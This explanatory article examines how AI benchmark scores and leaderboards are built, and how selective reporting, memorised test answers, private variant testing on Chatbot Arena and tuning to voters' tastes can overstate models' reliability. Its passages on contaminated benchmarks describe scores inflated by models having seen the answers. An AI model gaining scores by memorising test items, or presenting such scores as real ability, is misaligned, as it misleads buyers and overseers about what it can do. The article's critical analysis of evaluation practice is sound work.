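# AI Leaderboards: How the Race for Benchmark Scores Can Hide Unreliable Systems

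## What benchmarks and leaderboards measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, used to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of these scores, and the press tends to repeat one of them, the headline score. This score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the system passed under specific test conditions, but readers often take it as a broader measure of how far they can depend on the system.

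The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove in a fixed surface from which surveyors measured heights. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' review of about 110 critical studies, defines an AI benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare models. Under this definition, the tasks represent a wider ability, such as mathematics or programming. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A score can be accurate even if the test has poor construct validity.

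### From one question to a rank

Humanity's Last Exam is a convenient benchmark to follow from start to finish because its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, documented nearly every step. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote in over a hundred subjects. In one ecology question, models must say how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone in the tendon of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The contributor had to supply a reference answer, in this case a number, and a written solution. Software then put each submission to several leading models of the time, and a question of this type went forward only if all of them got it wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees looked at it next, though the organisers did not expect them to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

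To test a new system, an evaluator sends it the question and asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A grader then decides whether the answer passes. Phan and colleagues used a second AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the grader and instructed it to judge only whether the final answer matched the reference answer, without attempting the problem itself. A match counts as one and anything else as zero. The score is the average over all the questions, so a correct answer to the hummingbird bone question adds 0.04 of a percentage point. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs the exam in much the same way, with one answer per question and an AI grader. Evaluators call the result pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. The leaderboard ranks systems by this percentage.

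Accuracy scores leave out a good deal of information. Since the grader compares only final answers, a lucky guess gets the same credit as a sound derivation, and a wrong answer is marked the same whether the system expressed doubt or certainty. Phan and colleagues analysed confidence separately by measuring calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI's o1, the best model on the full exam at the time, answered 8.0% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 83%. This was a serious defect for anyone hoping to rely on o1's answers to such questions, but a ranking by accuracy does not reflect it.

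### Graded tasks and human votes

Some leaderboards rank models by people's votes rather than by reference answers. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, a visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. A statistical method converts the votes into ratings, much as the Elo system does for chess players, so beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their pairings, and one with a 15-point lead about 52%.

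Grading works well for questions whose answers someone can check. Voting can cover letters, advice and explanations, which have no single right answer, and the requests come from users instead of test-writers. But voters reward whatever looks better to them at the time, and few will check the facts.

The same tasks can produce different leaders depending on whether models are scored against written requirements or compared with each other. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, uses both methods. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, by 1,800 to 1,785 in the head-to-head ranking, but Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often. If the ratings use the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means Opus 5.5 would win only about 52% of comparisons. The head-to-head ranking also depends on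 a judge's view of the finished work, as *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. A buyer with a strict specification might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do. Reliability covers how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly, how well it signals that it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. An average score mixes the two, so it can hide large differences in reliability.

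Suppose an office has 100 kinds of form to process and tests two systems, which both score 80%. One system, called Fixed, always misreads the same 20 kinds, all of them handwritten. The other, called Random, misreads a different 20 kinds on each run, with no pattern.

| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Forms whose result changes between two runs | 0 | about 32 |
| Forms read correctly in all of three runs | 80 | about 51 |
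| Forms read correctly at least once in three runs | 80 | about 99 |

Within a week or so, the staff will notice that Fixed fails only on handwritten forms. They can then send those forms to a person, and Fixed will make no mistakes on the rest. Random's errors are unpredictable. It may get a form wrong today that it got right yesterday, so somebody has to check all 100, and most of the saving disappears. The problem gets worse when tasks depend on one another. If a case file needs ten forms and Random has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole file right about 11% of the time. Fixed gets the whole file right every time, provided nothing in it is handwritten.

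Random can be the better choice when wrong answers are easy to recognise. If the task is to write a computer program that must pass a set of checks, the office can rerun Random until it succeeds, and within three attempts it will solve nearly everything. Fixed will never read the handwritten forms, however often it tries. The value of an 80% score therefore depends on how easily a particular user can check the answers, which no leaderboard can measure. However, a leaderboard's operators could distinguish the two systems by running the test twice and publishing the results for each task.

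Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants (a measure in the style of pass^k, which counts only tasks solved in all of k attempts), the same five averaged 85.8%. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose prompts partly for the "shock value" of seeing a leading model fail, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary office work. Still, a reader who saw only the single-attempt scores would expect one failure in every 25 to 50 tries and have no warning of the inconsistency.

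### How benchmarks came to steer the field

Benchmarks have influenced which research gets money and attention for about four decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces this influence to 1987, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran its first speech-to-text benchmark. The most advanced AI methods of the day could not beat plain statistical ones. According to the magazine, this result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period when interest waned and funding dried up.

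A benchmark also helped to end it. ImageNet was a contest in sorting photographs into categories, and in 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat the other programs by a wide margin. Researchers then turned to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which led to today's language models. In both years a common test settled an argument that might otherwise have continued, because rival methods were tested on the same data and scored by the same rule. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed about a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt thinks they are fundamentally broken and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

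According to Eriksson and colleagues, officials will use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

### Goodhart's law

A number with that much influence becomes a goal in itself. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

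School tests show how incentives can make scores less informative. If nobody prepares for an arithmetic test, the pupils with high marks are mostly the ones who are good at arithmetic, because little else affects the marks. If the teacher's pay depends on the class average, the teacher can raise it by teaching arithmetic, drilling recurring question types, or suggesting that the weakest pupils stay at home on the day of the test. All of these raise the average, but only teaching arithmetic makes the whole class better at it. The pupils may have learned a lot, but an outsider can no longer tell how much from their marks.

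The law can apply even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. The developer has selected partly for ability and partly for whatever happened to suit that test. The size of the second part depends on how easy shortcuts are compared with real improvement, which varies between benchmarks.

### From 8% to 74.2% on one exam

Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because older tests were saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the tests to separate them. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a widely used exam across many academic subjects. The new exam was meant to leave plenty of room for improvement, and in early 2025 the top model, o1, scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues nevertheless thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude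 Mythos Preview reached 64.7% with tools, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, also with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The first and last scores in that rise are not quite comparable. The first was low partly by design, because the makers had removed questions that models could answer, and o1 was one of the models they used for screening. Much of its 8.0% must have come from questions it had previously got wrong. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a model can miss a question on one run and answer it correctly on the next, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The screening probably lowered the score by a few points rather than dozens, because o3-mini, which was not used for screening, scored only 13.4%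 on the questions without images.

Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% from reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to a summary of Anthropic's own test report, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. A model that searches the web can also find the answers themselves, because copies of the exam and articles about it are online. Anthropic blocked known pages of this kind, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if it was found to come from such a page.

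Even so, the evidence suggests that most of the rise on this exam is real. The best score without tools rose from 8.0% to 56.8% in about fifteen months. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a similar independent result of 53% for Claude Fable 5, a record at the time, although the model refused 9% of the questions. Tools and an artificially low starting score might explain about a dozen of the 66 points between o1 and Fable 5.2. Leaked answers could explain some more, though nobody knows exactly how much. The remainder is too large to explain unless newer models can answer hard questions that earlier ones could not.

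Phan and colleagues wrote in advance that high accuracy on their benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently. They also estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. Some of those experts will be mistaken, but a system with perfect knowledge might still score well below 100%. Somewhere above the mid-eighties, a higher score may begin to reflect agreement with disputed official answers.

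## Why a high score pays

Developers have commercial reasons to want the top score on an exam like this one. Companies announce their scores, the press repeats them, and investors and buyers read them. Companies also use the same tests to decide what to improve in their next models. The announcements are public, and surveys show that buyers look at rankings, but it is much less clear whether investors respond to scores in particular or to new models in general.

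### What companies print at launch

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) shows how much choice goes into a score table. Near the top of the post, published on 23 April, OpenAI put a table of nine results for GPT‑5.5 and its rivals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full results at the bottom have 37 rows, 24 of which include a score for at least one rival. In eight of those 24 rows, a rival beat every OpenAI model listed, and none of those eight results appears in the table at the top.

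| Test | GPT‑5.5 | Best rival | In the top table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.7% | 69.4% | Yes |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 78.7% | 78.0% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 85.0% | 77.1% | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 58.6% | 64.3% | No |
| MCP Atlas (using outside tools) | 75.3% | 79.1% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 41.4% | 46.9% | No |

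OpenAI also left some wins out of the top table, including ARC-AGI-2, so losing was not the only reason to omit a test. But eight of the table's nine rows include a rival, and none of those eight is a loss for GPT‑5.5. Eight rows drawn at random from the 24 would include no losses only about 2% of the time. OpenAI didn't hide the losses, which appear further down the page, but a reader who stops at the top table will overestimate GPT‑5.5's lead, even if every number there is accurate.

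The footnotes can matter as much as the choice of tests. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a change request from a real software project and runs tests on the code it writes. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, a week before GPT‑5.5, it reported a score of 64.3%. In a footnote, it disclosed that its checks for memorised answers had flagged some of the problems in this test and two related ones. It said Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held up when those problems were excluded but, as the blogger ddxgz pointed out, it did not identify them or give the score without them. OpenAI then published SWE-Bench Pro scores in its GPT‑5.5 post with its own warning that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" (quoted in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

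Anthropic's assurance covers the gap between two of its own models, so it doesn't much help a buyer choose between Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5. Those two were 5.7 points apart, or about 42 of the 731 tasks in the public set. If Opus 4.7 had memorized a few dozen more answers than GPT‑5.5, most of its lead could disappear. It might equally have memorized fewer, and neither company published enough for a reader to tell.

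Companies sometimes publish footnotes that make their own results look worse. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic raised the older Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8% after adjusting the software around the model. Opus 4.7 scores 73.1% in OpenAI's table, so the correction turned an apparent improvement into a slight decline. The decline was less embarrassing because Anthropic had said it tried to reduce the new model's cyber abilities during training. Still, few people would have noticed if Anthropic had left the old score alone.

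### Tests that nobody else can run

OpenAI's top table also includes "Expert-SWE (Internal)", an in-house programming test. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. GPT‑5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor, GPT‑5.4, scored 68.5%. The table lists no results for other companies' models. The full tables contain two more tests labeled "Internal", one on investment-banking models and one on hacking challenges.

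Ganhotra objects that OpenAI disclosed nothing about Expert-SWE's contents or vetting, and that outsiders cannot check the result. He makes the same complaint about an internal coding evaluation in the Opus 4.7 post and about CursorBench, an in-house benchmark from the programming software company Cursor. Cursor headlined the launch of its Composer 2.5 model with CursorBench scores.

There is a decent case for private tests, because unpublished questions are much less likely to end up in anybody's training data, the problem that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned in footnotes on SWE-Bench Pro. But the company also picks the tasks, sets the grading rule and decides whether to report the result. If GPT‑5.5 had done worse than GPT‑5.4 on Expert-SWE, OpenAI could have left the test out. The 73.1% is reasonable evidence that OpenAI saw an improvement on work it cares about, but buyers can't use it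 to compare GPT‑5.5 with other companies' models.

Customers run private tests too, and AI companies quote the results as endorsements in launch posts. Anthropic published 28 endorsements with Opus 4.7. Cursor's chief executive reported that the model cleared 70% on CursorBench, against 58% for Opus 4.6, and the security company XBOW reported 98.5% against 54.5% on a test of reading images. Customers have less reason than Anthropic to flatter the model, and they know their own work better. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and it was unlikely to choose one whose results got worse.

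### From the launch post to the news

Reporters handle these numbers with varying care. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gave Opus 4.7's 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro near the top of the story, alongside Opus 4.6's 53.4% and GPT‑5.4's 57.7%. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Fortune (2025) repeated the claim that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on every major reasoning test, but attributed the claim to Google. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* went further and warned readers that comparisons were limited, because several tests had no scores for rival models and Expert-SWE had none at all.

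News stories do repeat scores from launch posts, and some reporters examine them first. Ganhotra says the trade press treats scores as proof that a model is ready for business use. That may be right, but a handful of articles can't establish how common it is. To find out, someone would have to count how many launch stories in a large sample mention the test conditions.

### Investors

Some professional investors read benchmark results. According to LongPort's *The Google Gemini 3 model has gained market recognition*, analysts at the investment firm D.A. Davidson praised Gemini 3 based on "preliminary tests and benchmark scores". Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by as much as 6.6% the next day. A week after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Alphabet had gained 11% in five days. It is hard to credit these gains to a benchmark score, though, because Google was also putting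 the model into products with hundreds of millions of users, which is a reason to buy the shares regardless of how the model scored.

The best study of the question is *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The researchers measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price moved with the weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. They then looked at 29 releases by five leading developers. Over the five days after a release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. After the researchers adjusted for standard explanations of share returns, the difference was 0.9%, and only weakly significant. The 36 releases by other developers had less effect.

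This is decent evidence that new models from leading developers affect financial markets. But it provides little evidence about benchmark scores, because the researchers did not separate record-setting releases from others. Also, most of the exposed companies are not AI developers. The highest-ranked large company was AppLovin, which sells advertising software, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the study period.

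*Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an anonymous analysis from Synopticon Research, covers 392 occasions on which a model set a record on one of 46 benchmarks. Its headline conclusion is that share prices don't react to records, but its table contains statistically significant price movements, with Google up 2.4% on average and Microsoft, as a stand-in for OpenAI, down 1.3%. A careful statistician would probably trust neither the headline nor the table, because one launch can set several records at once and the analysis then counts the same price movement several times. For Microsoft's own four records, the table gives an infinite test statistic, which happens only when all four returns are identical.

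It is therefore still unclear whether a higher score raises a developer's value. The question is even harder to answer for private companies, because funding rounds are infrequent and the price depends on revenue, growth and many other factors.

### Buyers

The evidence on buyers is better. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers, the executives who run corporate technology, across 15 industries. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies increasingly use outside rankings such as LMArena as an initial filter, alongside tests with their own data and feedback from developers. One executive said it was hard to choose without trying the models. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy in decisions about what to buy.

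Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in its finding that customers pay attention to rankings. It disclosed a stake in OpenAI in its follow-up survey, and SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) lists it among the investors in LMArena, whose ranking it used as its example. The finding is still believable because it is modest.

Even a place on the shortlist is valuable. In the follow-up, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) put average spending on language models at about $7 million per company. Their 100 executives came from very large firms, and the survey company did not choose them at random, so the average business surely spends less. The executives said they adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because the models' capabilities had improved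 rapidly. Yet 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, easy integration and simpler purchasing.

Usage records also suggest that scores are only part of how customers choose a model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Programmers mostly used models near the top of the benchmark rankings, but people doing translation or role-play were content with much lower-scoring ones. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet they handled under 30% of the traffic. Customers were evidently paying for something the benchmarks did not measure. That could be reliability, but brand, support or data security would explain it equally well.

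People who understand the weaknesses of leaderboards use them too. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers. Almost all deeply distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, though they relied more on colleagues when choosing a model. Those who worked on language processing also felt pressure to compare their results with the best published system, while researchers in some other fields reported no such pressure. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest why leaderboards have survived criticism, since checking even a doubtful ranking takes less time than trying every model.

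### Tuning the next model

Developers rarely explain how benchmark results affect their training decisions, so most of the evidence is indirect. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that developers often rely on scores to decide where to put money and research effort. It also describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after researchers corrected errors. A developer who had used the original ranking to choose a model to build on would have passed over one of the best.

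Developers will pay for high scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. That money was spent on taking the test, and training a model towards a test can cost far more. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but has a "much clearer playbook" than creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

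LMArena's funding announcement, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*, provides more direct evidence. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that use LMArena's evaluations to improve their models for practical uses and "user preferences". These companies are therefore learning from the same voters who rank their models. This may well improve their products, since the votes come from real users, but it also means that a model could rise in the ranking because its developer focused more closely on what those voters like.

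On static tests, the effect of tuning is hard to separate from general progress. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming ability must account for much of the rise. Memorised answers and training on similar tasks would also raise the score, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

### The companies that run the leaderboards

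LMArena, now called Arena, began as a project by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when investors valued it at $1.7 billion. The venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the second round. Its customers include the model makers OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

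These customers buy AI Evaluations, a service Arena introduced in September 2025 that analyzes in detail how users respond to their models. By December it was bringing in $30 million a year, and by June 2026 more than $100 million a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if a large customer left. The research firm Sacra infers from the fast growth that a small number of AI labs and large companies provided the early revenue.

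A leaderboard company might favour its paying customers. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) summarises Arena's argument that selling the top rank, even for a nine-figure sum, would destroy the business because the ranking is valuable only while people believe it. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reports Arena's claim that only anonymous votes count towards the official rankings. A voter who does not know which model wrote an answer cannot easily favour a paying customer.

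This is a good argument against outright bribery, but a weaker one against more ordinary kinds of influence. A lab that buys detailed data on voters' tastes can train its next model to suit them and climb the ranking, even if Arena applies its rules strictly. A lab that cannot afford the data has to guess. Some developers have also privately tested unreleased models on the site. Arena itself has to decide which models to include, how to filter votes and when to change its rules, while depending on a few large customers who care about the outcome. None of this shows that Arena has favoured anyone, but blind voting protects only one part of the process, and outsiders need to be able to check the rest.

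### Whether criticism costs anything

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing tools for raising their valuations. He says they have noticed that valuations go up when they report good results and do not go down when "obscure academics" question those results. Reiter contrasts this with ordinary software companies, which have no wish to cheat on their own tests because they want to find faults before customers do. If he is right, an AI company has little reason to look hard for problems in its own results.

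Reiter offers no price data for either half of this claim, and neither do the studies of share prices. But the timing of launches makes the imbalance plausible even if investors take academics seriously. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically keeps its place for only a few months. Finding flaws in a benchmark can take much longer. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, an earlier programming test, in August 2024 and publicly gave up on it in February 2026. By then, several generations of models had been released with its scores in their launch posts and then replaced, so a correction could affect hardly any of their sales.

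Customers push in the other direction, and can do so much faster. In April 2026 a senior director at the chipmaker AMD complained in a widely shared post that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Users speculated that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power. Anthropic denied making changes to redirect computing power to other projects. When it launched Opus 4.7 that week, it also raised the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, though this may not have been a response to the complaint.

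Buyers also notice failures that a good average can hide. One endorsement in Anthropic's post came from Genspark, which makes AI agents. Its technology chief called avoiding endless loops the most important quality in daily use, because a model that gets stuck on 1 in 18 requests wastes computing power and blocks users. If that model handled the rest correctly, it would score about 94% on a benchmark.

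The effect of this pressure depends on how easily customers can leave. In the 2026 survey, 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three families, a share that had risen from 68% in less than a year, so most had an alternative. Moving work to another model is harder. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models still sent over 90% of their usage to one of them, and executives in the 2025 survey said that switching was becoming more expensive because they had tuned long sets of instructions to a particular model. Customers who do leave may be reacting to unreliable work without ever learning that the company's scores were misleading.

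OpenAI's conduct is the best counterexample to Reiter. The company said it stopped using SWE-bench Verified because it found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because so many of the tasks were faulty. Both decisions cast doubt on results OpenAI had published for its own models, and a company that cared only about marketing would have kept quiet about the problems.

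OpenAI gave up less than it seems, at least the second time. GPT‑5.5 had trailed Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro in April, and a company loses less by disowning a test on which a competitor is ahead. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either case, so nobody outside the company could work out what GPT‑5.5 or Opus 4.7 would have scored on the sound tasks alone.

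## Publishing the best of many results

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score will usually overstate how good that version is, even if it recorded every score correctly. A public ranking overstates its leader's ability in the same way, although nobody has chosen which result to publish. In both cases the top score partly reflects luck, and simple statistics can estimate how much of the score is due to it.

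### Why the highest score is too high

A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so a system's score differs a little from its true level, the average it would get over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The typical size of this difference is called the standard error. For a system with a true level of 75%, the standard error on a 500-task benchmark is about 1.9 percentage points.

Suppose a developer tests two equally good variants of a model and keeps only the higher score. Each score is right on average, so the midpoint between them is too. The higher score lies above that midpoint by half the gap between the two, so on average it is too high by half the typical gap. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, that is 0.56 standard errors.

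Testing more variants inflates the best score further. A single score has an 84% chance of landing less than one standard error above the true level. The chance that 27 scores all do so is 0.84 to the 27th power, or about 1%. The chance that all 27 land less than two standard errors above it is about 54%. The best of 27 therefore tends to land near two standard errors above the true level, with an average of 2.0.

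| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | The same on a 500-task test with a true level of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 points |

These figures assume the errors are independent. But variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and the best one gains less than the table shows.

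Real variants also differ in quality. If their true differences are spread as widely as the errors in their scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant will remain on a fresh test, because the other half was luck. A developer can estimate how much was luck by testing the winner again on new questions, but it has little reason to publish the second, lower score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

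Chatbot Arena, the ranking based on users' votes, let developers test many unreleased models and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the site's ranking for image tasks. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers.

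The developer saw each variant's score in private and could drop any variant. LMArena, the site's operator, published a score only for the model that the developer released. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it would list that model once 2,000 votes had accumulated since the start of testing. The votes that led a developer to choose a variant could therefore also count towards its public score, and this kind of reuse makes the best of many results too high.

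Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so they could not measure what Meta gained. Instead, they ran a small experiment. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling LMArena that the two were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

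The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap between them is unremarkable, even though it separated them by four places. The 38-point gap in the second pair is harder to explain by luck alone and probably includes a real difference in what voters liked. Two pairs are too few to show how much a developer would gain on average, but the arithmetic above allows a rough estimate. If the margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. On the usual Elo scale, a model that was truly 22 points stronger would win only about 53% of its contests. Private testing can therefore move a model up several places, but the higher rank gives almost no evidence of whether users would notice the difference.

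Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete in the ranking. The researchers disclose this in the paper and explain that they began the project when they suspected that the site was showing one of Cohere's models to voters too rarely. Cohere would benefit from rules that held back larger rivals, so the paper's claims need checking against the operator's reply. LMArena also had an interest in defending the ranking, because its business depended on it.

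### Unequal access to users' questions

Testing many variants also brings in more data, because a developer that runs its own model can record every question the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%. The site also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of the contests in a day, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever exceeded 3.3%.

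Old questions help a developer prepare for new ones. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, 500 questions taken from the site, with an AI model as the judge. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The Arena data did not raise their scores on MMLU, the academic exam, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

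This is good evidence that Arena data improves answers to Arena-style questions, but that the improvement does not carry over to academic knowledge. A company that needs a model to read contracts might not benefit from the improvement.

The researchers also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it had officially retired only 47. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model's rating still depends on old contests, even as the questions change. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through a shift in questions changed the final ranking. The researchers chose the models' strengths themselves, so the simulation shows that such errors can happen but does not measure how large they are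 on the real site.

### What LMArena disputed

The most important disagreement was over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated the testing of many variants and reported large gains, though they inconsistently gave the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. When LMArena used its own data to simulate luck alone, 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points.

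LMArena's figure looks about right. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it would score about 25 points too high. The 100-point claim can only be true if the variants differ a good deal in quality, in which case most of the gain is real, at least by voters' preferences.

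LMArena was less convincing about whether it had treated developers equally. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could enter several variants, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Yet it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing one had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. Those labs may have had fewer variants to test, or they may not have known that they were allowed to test several.

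Two other disputes are smaller than they seem. The two sides nearly agree on how much of the data open models received. LMArena objected to a claim of only 8.8%, when its own records showed 40.9%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's separate figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%. LMArena also correctly pointed out that the training experiment's headline gain of 112% came from Arena-Hard, where no people vote, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points a developer could gain on the live site.

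In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the released model. The programmer Simon Willison thought this avoided the main question. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) objected that developers could still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest, and asked for a footnote giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. With the number alone, readers could take a model's score at face value if it was the only variant tested, or allow for up to two standard errors of luck if it was the best of 27.

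### How the rules changed

LMArena changed its rules within a month. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena marked the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. It also promised a public list of retired models and said from July it would publish all the votes behind the ranking.

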